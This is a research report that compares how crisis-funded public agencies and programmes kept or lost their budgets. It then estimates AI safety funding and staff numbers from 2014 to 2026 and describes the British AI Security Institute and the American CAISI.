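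| Case | Source of money | Legal duty | Organised beneficiaries | Routine output between crises | Industry's own stake | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Yearly taxes | Yes | Contractors and their home states | Flights and research | Contracts | 0.33 (1975) |
| NSF research grants | Yearly taxes | Yes | University scientists | New grants every year | Little | 1.11 (1975) |
| NSF education | Yearly taxes | Yes | Weak | Courses for teachers | None | 0.27 (1975) |
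| NTSB | Yearly taxes | Yes | Pilots, airlines, passengers | Accident reports | Strong | Its duties, with more independence (1977) |
| INPO | Dues from utilities | None | Utilities | Plant inspections | Very strong | Its inspections (1989) |
| Health department grants (PHEP) | Yearly taxes | Yes | Health departments | Plans, laboratory tests | None | 0.45 (2013) |
| Hospital preparedness grants | Yearly taxes | Yes | Weak | Joint planning | Slight | 0.56 (2013), 0.40 (2014) |
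| Project BioShield | Ten-year advance fund, then yearly taxes | Yes | Vaccine and drug makers | Deliveries to the stockpile | Sales | About 90% of the original yearly average (2026) |
| International Health Regulations | No fund | Treaty | None | Reports to the WHO | None | 64 of 196 countries said they met the standard (2014) |
| Ebola preparedness abroad | Five-year emergency money | Weak | Aid groups | Training and surveillance | None | 0.14 to 0.40 (2020) |
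| CEPI | Multi-year pledges | None | Vaccine developers | Vaccine research | Some | Its projects, but less than half its target at the 2022 summit |

Of the tax-funded programmes with a retention share, only the NSF's research grants kept more than three fifths of their gain. The NSF's two programmes are also the closest cases here to a controlled comparison, since the same agency ran both under the same law. Most of the other cases differ in several features, so larger samples of agencies are a useful check.

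### Whether agencies die

Political scientists long assumed that government bodies almost never close. Kaufman (1976) tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* by checking how many of the 175 organisations inside American executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. He found 148, so only about 15% had disappeared. But his method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, a period that includes the New Deal and the Second World War. Kaufman admitted that his sample favoured continuity.

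David Lewis, another political scientist, included short-lived agencies in his count. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), he followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62%. He counted an agency as dead if the government had abolished it along with its functions, or had changed its name, location and functions all at once.

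Lewis then estimated each agency's hazard rate, the chance that an agency still alive at the start of a year would end during it. Raising *e* to the power of each of his coefficients gives the risk relative to an otherwise similar agency:

| Condition | Relative yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | 0.5 |
| The President belongs to a different party from the one in office at the founding | 1.7 |
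| One party controls both Congress and the White House | 2.0 |
| The country is at war | 2.6 |
| The founders meant the agency to be temporary | 3.7 |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | 0.9, statistically indistinguishable from 1 |

The last row is most relevant to a funding boom. Lewis also tested the size of each agency's founding budget and again found no detectable effect. Extra money therefore does not seem to make an agency much safer, and a change of President can put even a well-funded one at risk.

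An agency's risk of being closed also varies with its age. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) assume that creating an agency is risky and closing it is costly, so politicians wait for evidence of failure before they act. They found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency opens. Agencies were less likely to be closed when deficits were high, which may be because closing and replacing an agency is itself expensive.

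Most of these agencies had nothing to do with a crisis. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) covers a closer match, 63 bodies that the Roosevelt administration set up between 1933 and 1936 in response to the Depression. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, and 16 still existed in 2007. A Democratic President and Congress, not the New Deal's opponents, made 83% of the closures, often because the emergency had passed. Relief organisations lasted an average of 8 years, compared with 31 for the rest.

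Some features protected a body only after several years. Bodies run by a board or commission were at greater risk of termination than others for their first six and a half years, and at lower risk afterwards. Bodies independent of existing departments followed a similar pattern, with the change at about five and a half years. Bodies that Congress created by law lasted longer on average (37 years against 23), but the difference was not statistically significant once Boin and colleagues allowed for other features. With only 63 bodies, they could easily have missed a real effect.

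### What happens to a policy after it passes

An agency can survive while later governments undo the policy it was supposed to carry out. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines this problem by following six American reforms after Congress passed them. According to Brown University, where he teaches, he concluded that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests and give new groups a reason to defend the change.

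Airline deregulation is the clearest success. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had shielded airlines from competition, so airlines that wanted the old rules back had no regulator left to lobby. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but did not change how Congress writes tax law. Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform* recounts that by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undid parts of the reform. A 1988 law that expanded medical cover for the elderly lasted about a year, because wealthier pensioners refused to pay for benefits they already had.

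Patashnik and Zelizer's later article, *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, describes ways in which a new policy fails to build support. One is spreading money too thinly. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate help on a dozen poor cities, but Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money. No group received enough to fight for the programme, and within a few years the government merged it into another. The hospital preparedness grants have the same weakness.

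Delayed benefits are another danger. The Social Security Act of 1935 began collecting payroll taxes in 1937 but promised no monthly pensions until 1942. Congress brought the start forward to 1940 and made the pensions more generous, which helped to save the scheme. Prevention programmes can't bring their benefits forward so easily, because the main benefit is that something does not happen.

Patashnik and Zelizer also warned in 2013 that opponents of a law passed in a crisis can use its origin as an argument against it once the crisis is over. Their example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 crash. In 2018 Congress exempted many mid-sized banks from its strictest rules. But complete repeal is unusual. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that a spending programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so roughly nine in ten survive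 the decade. Spending programmes therefore seem to outlast the agencies that run them, though a programme can survive on a much smaller budget.

### Fees and dues

INPO's budget was still growing three decades after Three Mile Island, and no legislature could cut it. There is also some evidence from a larger sample, British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. James, Petrovsky and colleagues found that ministers tended to close agencies their predecessors had created, but that agencies with more financial autonomy had some protection.

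The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fee income did not stop the President from dismissing a commissioner in 2025 or keep experienced staff from leaving, and Congress still sets the agency's spending. INPO avoids this political control because the utilities own it, but it also keeps its findings from the public. Fees make a safety body's income steadier but give the payers more influence over it.

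Where no industry will pay, government money approved years in advance is a partial substitute. BioShield's ten-year fund and CDC's five-year Ebola money both supported work for a limited time, after which it depended on the ordinary budget.

### Duties in law

Nixon could abolish the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973 because no law required him to keep it. Congress created the White House science office by statute three years later, and it still exists. Both outcomes fit Lewis's finding that statutory agencies are about half as likely to close as other agencies.

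But Congress can leave a law in place and remove its funding. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, then stopped funding the office in 1995 without repealing the law. In 2025 the executive branch similarly let the pandemic office's staff go. The International Health Regulations never came with money for the duties they impose.

Congress sometimes adds further protection by insulating an agency from the President. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) found that agencies were safer if they sat outside existing departments, had leaders with fixed terms and had limits on how many appointees could come from one party. The nuclear commission has all three protections, but the President still dismissed one of its members. Lewis's data end in 1997, so they cannot show how well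 this insulation works against a President who contests it.

### People who would miss the programme

The NSF's research grants, which university scientists applied for every year, lasted far better than its courses for teachers. Companies with BioShield contracts also had a reason to defend them.

Organised beneficiaries did not always protect a programme's funding. NASA's contractors were rich and well connected, but the agency still lost two thirds of the funding it gained in its boom. Health departments depended on PHEP preparedness grants for thousands of salaries, while hospitals barely noticed their share of preparedness money, yet ten years after the peak the hospital programme had kept more of its gain. PHEP kept more only once the hospital programme took a large cut in 2014. Organised beneficiaries probably help a programme most when cuts are already under discussion, and they can't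 keep an expensive project going once it has met its goal.

Beneficiaries can also protect the wrong thing, as the American stockpile's heavy spending on anthrax vaccine suggests.

### Useful work in quiet years

A body that does useful work every week has a reason to exist between disasters. Even in years without an accident, the Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots who use it some protection from penalties, and inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations are useful to utilities.

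Good work alone does not reliably protect an organization from closure or restrictions. The Office of Technology Assessment was still publishing reports when Congress closed it. Canada's early-warning unit scanned for outbreaks every day, but in 2019 its managers restricted the alerts it could send. James and colleagues found no link between how well a British agency met its targets and its risk of closure, and the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better. Routine output seems to matter mainly because it creates users who would complain if it stopped, so it may not be a separate reason that gains last.

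### An industry that fears its own accidents

Companies may resist safety reforms that they later support. Elaine Kamarck, who organised the White House aviation commission of 1996 and 1997, remembers "much kicking and screaming" from the airlines and the FAA over its proposals. When she left government, she was unsure whether anyone would act on them. Ten years later the *New York Times* credited the commission's reforms for some of the improvement in airline safety. By then airlines and manufacturers were helping to choose the remedies.

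The Boeing 737 MAX crashes suggest that a company's own interest in safety is not enough. Boeing had an enormous amount to lose from a crash, and the FAA trusted Boeing employees to do much of the checking. A crash hurts Boeing far more than its rival Airbus, which may even gain orders. A meltdown at one nuclear plant, by contrast, could close all the others, so each utility wants inspectors inside other utilities' plants. An industry's self-interest therefore protects safety best where companies share the damage from each other's failures and can check each other's work.

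### A boom without a shock

Even a programme with secure money can get into trouble by growing too fast. The doubling of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget is a useful test because no accident or epidemic began it. Scientific societies, disease groups and universities lobbied for the money, and advocates placed opinion articles with poll-tested messages, according to *Doubling Down*, a later study of the increase. The shock of 2001 played a small part at the end, since about $1.5 billion of the 2003 budget was for biodefence.

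The budget of the US National Institutes of Health rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that the coalition in Congress had wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the government chose five. The budget grew about 14% a year before inflation, twice the rate the ten-year plan would have needed. The Bush administration and Congress then held it roughly flat, and inflation began to reduce its real value.

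The two economists use a model that others developed for factories to explain the trouble. A firm that expects more orders buys machines until it has enough, and then its purchases collapse even if orders stay high. In science, the machines correspond to researchers. Suppose a field has 1,000 posts and 5% of the holders leave each year. If funding grows by 10%, the field hires 150 people, 100 for new posts and 50 to replace those who left. If funding then stops growing, the field has 1,100 posts and hires only the 55 people needed to replace those who leave. Vacancies have fallen by 63% without any cut in the budget, and a 5% cut would eliminate them.

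Fast growth also costs more while it lasts, because laboratories compete for the same trained people and equipment. Economists often assume that this adjustment cost rises with the square of the yearly increase. If a budget has to grow by an amount *G* over *T* years in equal steps, the total adjustment cost is

*T* × *c* × (*G* ÷ *T*)² = *cG*² ÷ *T*,

where *c* is a constant. Taking ten years instead of five halves the cost. The square is a convenient assumption, but any cost that rises more than proportionately with speed favours a slower path.

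During the doubling, the number of awards rose with the number of new proposals, and about 25% of these proposals succeeded. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH cut new awards by 20%. That alone would have lowered the success rate to 20%, but scientists who feared losing their laboratories had a reason to submit a second proposal, so the number of proposals rose and the rate fell further. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article by the same economists in *Issues in Science and Technology*. On the NIH's broader count of research project grants, applications rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to more than 40,000 in 2006, and the success rate fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006.

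Much of the harm fell on young researchers. Postdoctoral researchers, who work in senior scientists' laboratories on temporary contracts, had grown quickly in number during the boom and began looking for permanent posts as openings disappeared. The NIH also cut the number of principal investigators in its own laboratories by 9%. Some of the pressure predated the boom. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant had risen from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005, and the extra money did not reverse the trend.

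The two economists write that the later decline largely undid the doubling, but their figures suggest a milder fall. Adjusted for research costs, the budget rose by 66% and then fell by 10.9% by 2007. If it started at 100, it peaked at 166 and fell to about 148, so it kept about 73% of its gain (a retention share of 0.73). Careers still suffered, as they had in physics after 1968, so a high retention share doesn't rule out a bad outcome for the people a boom attracted.

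Issues in Science and Technology acknowledges that it is uncertain what a slower doubling would have achieved. American biomedical publications kept rising at about their old pace, which suggests that the surge bought less research than it might have. Slow growth is also risky, because Congress has to keep voting for increases after the policy window has closed. One way to reduce that risk is to take the money quickly and spend it slowly. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend bridge funding, a reserve that keeps laboratories running when grants level off. They also want governments to aim to spend a lasting share of national income on research, rather than set a round target such as doubling.

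### Which features have the strongest support

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, especially when the features tend to occur together. INPO has fee income, organised users, regular output and a frightened industry, so its success could be due to any of these or to the combination. The cases are also famous partly because they lasted. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who studies the deaths of international organisations since 1815, argues that a similar bias has led scholars to overestimate how robust those organisations are.

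The number of agencies that survive depends on how survival is defined. Libgober (2020) points out that if the same staff do the same work under a new legal name, Kaufman's approach counts the agency as surviving, while Lewis's may count it as terminated. Survival also does not prove that an agency is useful, since the British results suggest that closures do little to weed out poor performers.

With those cautions, creating a body by statute has the best statistical support. A statute protects a body's existence much better than its staff or budget, and the New Deal data leave some doubt about whether it does even that. The strongest evidence on protecting funding is for having an organised group that uses or receives something from the programme every year, because the NSF comparison holds the agency and the law constant. The case for regular funding over emergency money is also good. The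 Ebola programme faced a sharp drop in funding until its base budget rose, though a hostile executive can override a regular appropriation, as happened in 2025.

The evidence for fee funding as a general remedy is weaker. Fees steadied income in nuclear power and gave British agencies some protection, but they require an industry that can pay and a regulator that can resist pressure from the companies paying it. The evidence on the pace of funding growth is more about its effects on people than on budgets. In both physics and biomedicine, the damage began when growth stopped, and it most hurt those who had entered the field while funding was still rising.

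## How much money and how many people AI safety has had, 2014 to 2026

AI safety has grown much faster than the National Institutes of Health did when Congress doubled the agency's budget. Total spending on the field was less than $2 million in 2014. Donors gave about $500 million in 2025 and expect to commit about three times that in 2026. Roughly 1,100 people worked in the field in 2025. These figures are less reliable than those for federal research or health aid because no government or international agency collects them. A few people compile them from grant records and staff pages, and two careful counts for the same year can differ by a factor of two or more.

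### How people make the estimates

Most estimates of AI safety funding start from grant databases. Large foundations publish lists of their grants, and an analyst picks out those that concern AI safety and adds them up by year. In August 2026 Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, launched a database called Trace that combines many such lists. *Announcing Trace* put the total at $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Manifund filled some gaps with rough estimates because it considers a guess more useful than a blank. For one fund, Trace shows $47 million of giving, but Manifund has itemised only 9% of it.

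Databases also list grants late. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, announced a $160 million grant in July 2026 that was still missing from its public list in November. Analysts therefore also rely on the totals that funders report. These can include unpublished grants, but each funder chooses what to count, and outsiders can't check the sum.

Analysts count staff by listing organisations and estimating how many full-time-equivalent staff each has from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. They can also estimate what companies spend on their own safety teams by multiplying the number of staff by a cost per person. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), Stephen McAleese guessed that the AI company Anthropic had 10 to 40 safety staff, each costing about $600,000 a year including overheads. For 25 people, that comes to $15 million a year. He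 estimated a total of $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

Surveys and interviews are better for finding shortages than for measuring the field's size. In late 2025, for example, 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders described a lack of senior researchers who could supervise newcomers, but their answers are little help in estimating how many people work in the field.

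### Why totals for the same year differ

The clearest disagreement is over Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. McAleese classed $63.6 million of its 2024 grants as AI safety, but Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure of $168 million for that year. McAleese counted grants in the public database that were aimed at risks from advanced AI. Coefficient counted everything it had committed to technical safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field). The gap is more than twice what McAleese found for all other funders in 2024.

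Counting company teams and universities widens the range of estimates further. McAleese's estimate of $32 million for companies would add about two fifths to what the three largest funders gave in 2023. For academic research not funded by the usual AI safety donors, his best guess was $1 million a year and his upper bound was $64 million. The figure depends mostly on whether research into making ordinary AI systems robust or transparent counts as AI safety.

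Yearly totals also depend on when a gift is counted. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from technology, received $665 million in cryptocurrency. McAleese left this gift out of his chart. If he had counted it in the year it arrived, 2021 would look larger than 2025. One reader instead assumed that the charity could turn about $300 million of it into cash and spread that over ten years, or $30 million a year. The charity's grants came to about $5 million in 2024 and $7 million in 2025, though it also spends money on its own work.

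Some money passes through two funders before it reaches a researcher. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so adding both funders' grants would count those dollars twice. McAleese removed that overlap, but analysts can do this only when funders publish whom they paid.

### The first ten years

The earliest series of funding figures is in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The centre supports effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money. It included organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from AI, as well as company researchers doing so, and tried to record spending in the year the work happened. In 2014 nearly all of that work took place at two institutes, one in Oxford and one in Berkeley.

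| Year | $ million | Who estimated it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | Centre for Effective Altruism | Work on existential risk from AI |
| 2015 | 3.28 | Centre for Effective Altruism | The same |
| 2016 | 6.56 | Centre for Effective Altruism | The same |
| 2017 | 10.5 (forecast) | Centre for Effective Altruism | The same |
| 2019 | about 40 | 80,000 Hours | Spending by effective altruists |
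| 2020 | 10 to 50 | Toby Ord | Work on reducing AI risk |
| 2023 | about 80 | McAleese | The three largest funders |
| 2024 | 111 | McAleese | Grants from the main funders |

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, used Open Philanthropy's database for its figure. Ord is a philosopher who writes about existential risk. McAleese quotes the 2017 estimate as about $9 million, but the centre forecast $10.5 million. The centre called this a very loose guess, so the difference is unimportant.

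McAleese's 2024 total of $111.2 million, which he counted from actual grant data, was also well below an earlier projection. A table under his post had projected $189 million for that year, including $20 million from the British government and $30 million from AI companies. His later count left out those two items, and without them the projection was $139 million.

Joining this table to later figures would exaggerate the growth. Replacing McAleese's 2024 figure for Coefficient with Coefficient's own raises that year's total from $111 million to about $216 million. His list also omits Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and directed less than $30 million that year. Including it puts the 2024 total between $216 million and $246 million. By that measure, funding roughly doubled in 2025 instead of growing fivefold.

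### Adding up the funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of 1 November 2026 lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The bulletin gives no totals, but its figures add up to $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The last column of the table replaces the weakest forecasts with better-supported amounts.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 as listed | 2026, cautious |
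|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 75 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 60 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 30 |
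| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 1,459 |

The 2025 total needs only modest corrections. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient combines two Coefficient funds, one of which may also pay for work on other catastrophic risks. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, which may leave out some policy grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $35 million covers all its grants, and McAleese classed only two thirds of its 2024 grants as AI safety. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund's own platform, so that sum is counted twice. The total omits the Future of Life Institute's $7 million. With these changes, it is about $500 million. It might be slightly higher, because the Astralis Foundation was already making grants but has no figure for the year.

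Forecasts affect the 2026 total more than overlaps do. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Longview's $200 million was a target on a page it has since taken down. The cautious column instead uses the $75 million Longview directed to all causes in 2025, which is probably too low because Longview expects to direct substantially more in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across several areas, including animal welfare, so the cautious column repeats its 2025 figure. Astralis had raised or promised $60 million by August.

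The known overlaps total at most $50 million. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own small grants. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's work, also put about $34 million into the latest rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient may have counted that money too. Subtracting the full $50 million leaves about $1.4 billion, so a fair range for 2026 is $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion.

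The main weakness of that range is that almost all of it consists of commitments rather than money paid out. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Some of its largest grants cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, received more than $70 million for two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million for three. These grants add $138 million to the 2026 total but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. By November, the public lists for the two Coefficient funds showed $287 million of 2026 grants, less than a third of what Coefficient expected to commit. The money paid out in 2026 will probably be well below the headline figure, and some 2027 work is probably already funded.

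Manifund's table leaves out several sources that would raise the total. The chip maker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years, which Manifund mentions but does not count. The table also omits government institutes and the companies' own safety teams, which have grown since McAleese estimated them in 2023.

### Compared with spending on AI itself

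Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Most of the increase is for data centres and their chips. The safety funders' $566 million was 0.14% of the 2025 figure, and their expected $1.85 billion is 0.26% of the 2026 figure (0.19% on the cautious count). Safety funding has therefore probably grown faster than capital spending in percentage terms, but the dollar gap between them has widened by more than $300 billion.

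These percentages measure scale, not how much safety research the world needs. A data centre is expensive because it contains hundreds of thousands of chips, while safety research is mostly salaries and may depend more on a few good ideas than on its budget. There is also no reason to think that doubling the number of data centres doubles the safety research worth doing. The comparison is still useful for judging which side of a policy argument can afford more researchers or lobbyists. The Los Angeles Times article *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI* (2026) lists OpenAI's $40 billion funding round as the largest single deal of 2025. That is about 70 times what the safety funders gave that year.

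The two sums are also connected. New safety money depends on the same few AI companies, whether it comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets, according to the technology news site TNW.

### A critic's total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies how people talk about technology, has traced the same donors and thinks a small circle of effective altruists has paid for much of the public fear of AI. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and her later map totals $2.88 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured.

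Weiss-Blatt's $2.88 billion is close to Trace's total at its launch, but the two figures cover different things. She maps a movement of hundreds of think tanks, nonprofits and campaign groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Trace counts grants, many of which pay for laboratory research with no policy message. Both figures are running totals over many years, so neither is comparable to Manifund's $566 million for a single year. A running total is also a poor measure of panic and neglect, because it keeps rising even when yearly funding collapses. The total doesn't show whether the donors changed public opinion, which would take evidence about what people read and why they worry.

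### Counting people

Shulman's test was whether attention to AI would bring in more than a few hundred people, and by McAleese's count it did. McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 100 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, in 2022. His estimates for 2025 were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The total grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, an average of 40% a year, with technical staff growing by 26% a year and non-technical staff by 71%.

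McAleese also fitted curves to his data for 2010 to 2025, which show much slower growth, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. The rates are lower partly because the curves include the 2010s, when growth was slow, and partly because he assumed that each organisation had always had as many staff as it had in 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This assumption overstates staff numbers in the early years and so understates growth.

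The 40% growth rate, by contrast, is probably too high, because McAleese's 2025 list includes some organisations that had been working on safety for years but were missing from his 2022 list. Organisations in his 2025 tables that existed by the end of 2022 account for about 690 FTEs, after removing a duplicate entry. If they had all been at their 2025 size in 2022, the field would have grown by only 17% a year. Most were surely smaller then, so the true rate probably lies between 17% and 40%.

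The headcount itself is also uncertain. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said his group had about 18 technical staff, where McAleese had listed 10. McAleese's count also omits many Chinese groups and academics who don't call their work AI safety. It overcounts in other places, such as a Cambridge centre where it includes 25 people but a staff member guessed that only about a quarter of the work was relevant. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years were always upward and suggested that the technical count should still be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600.

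No one appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the field kept growing at between 17% and 40%, it would have about 1,300 to 1,500 FTEs. Some organisations have been growing faster. BlueDot went from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach 50 within a year, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. The funders in Manifund's table have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, more than half of them at Coefficient.

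Money is growing faster than people. The corrected 2025 total is about $450,000 per FTE, and the 2026 range is $0.9 million to $1.5 million per FTE. The ratio is crude, because companies and governments pay many of these people, and much of the 2026 money is for later years. But Coefficient also says it is encouraging grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent. It says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. The risk, as in the NIH doubling, is that growing organisations bid up salaries for the same researchers.

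### Growth before ChatGPT, and the dips since

AI safety funding grew fastest in percentage terms before ChatGPT existed. It grew by 87% a year from 2014 to 2019, from $1.75 million to about $40 million, and then by about 23% a year to McAleese's figure of $111 million in 2024. These figures use different definitions of AI safety funding. Inflation hardly affects the comparison, because American prices rose by only a little over a third between 2014 and 2025. Nearly all the growth in dollars is recent, and Coefficient's commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

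The steepest rise in safety donations began more than two years after ChatGPT's release, whereas Congress voted new money within months of the anthrax letters and within a year of Sputnik. A simple story of shock and panic does not fit this timing well. Coefficient attributes its expansion mainly to rapid progress in AI, the revenue of AI companies, and a wave of new philanthropy that it wants the field to be ready for. These trends are continuing, and none of them provides an obvious date when the emergency will end.

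About three fifths of the full-time-equivalent staff in McAleese's 2025 count worked at organisations that predated the shock, meaning those founded by the end of 2022. Nearly a third of the staff at newer organisations worked at three government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

Total funding has not clearly fallen so far. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that it might drop sharply in 2018, when an early round of academic grants would run out. The estimate for 2019 was about four times the forecast for 2017, so other money evidently more than replaced those grants. Funding is more likely to have dipped around 2023. The FTX Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022, before the company behind it went bankrupt, but there is no consistent total for 2022 to compare that loss with.

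Some funders gave less in 2025 even though total funding for the field doubled. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving fell from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, then rose to $64 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its grants were typically $10,000 to $150,000 and often went to people working alone, so newcomers may have felt a shortage in 2025. BlueDot has since begun making grants of a similar size.

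A fall in staff would be harder to spot, because McAleese's shortcut would make a group that laid off half its researchers look as if it had always been small. Only closures show up, and three technical research groups on his list closed in 2024. They included the two institutes that had done nearly all the work ten years earlier, although the one in Berkeley carried on as an advocacy organisation.

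## Government AI safety bodies founded after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Governments reacted to ChatGPT sooner than most private donors. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became its chair in June, found that the responsible department employed only one full-time researcher working on such models.

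Like Sputnik, ChatGPT alarmed people by showing what a technology could do, not by causing a disaster. Much of the fear came from experts. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not commit any money to addressing it.

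Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. Britain turned its taskforce into one, and the Biden administration set up the other at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards.

### The British institute

The Sunak government said it would keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024/25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The promise had no legal force, but the institute survived the change of government in July 2024.

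The science department, DSIT, gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports a further £240 million from the government's 2025 spending plans. DSIT (2025) divides this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million did in 2025/26. Britain had no such body before the shock, so this implies a retention share of about 0.84. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow in real terms over the same years, so the institute's funding would have fallen relative to that budget.

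By 2025 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law. It has no legal power to demand a model for testing.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as cyber-attacks, fraud and weapons, with help from the defence ministry's science laboratory, according to Startups Magazine's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

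The institute continued its research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Later in 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as people intend. The pooled fund exceeds £27 million, and Manifund names Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers. Pooling lets the institute support more research than its own budget would allow. But some of the backers make the models the institute tests, which gives them a little of the influence that utilities have over INPO.

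### The American centre

Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. The explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriation, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, again sets a limit of "up to $10,000,000", not a guaranteed sum.

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI still tested models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with their developers. It also took on assessing foreign models and promoting American standards abroad.

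IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. A third of that was one-off money, part of a loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. IFP estimated that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. NIST gives a lower current figure, $11 million, and asked for $28 million for 2027, in a request that would cut its laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

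CAISI's duties grew before its budget did. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

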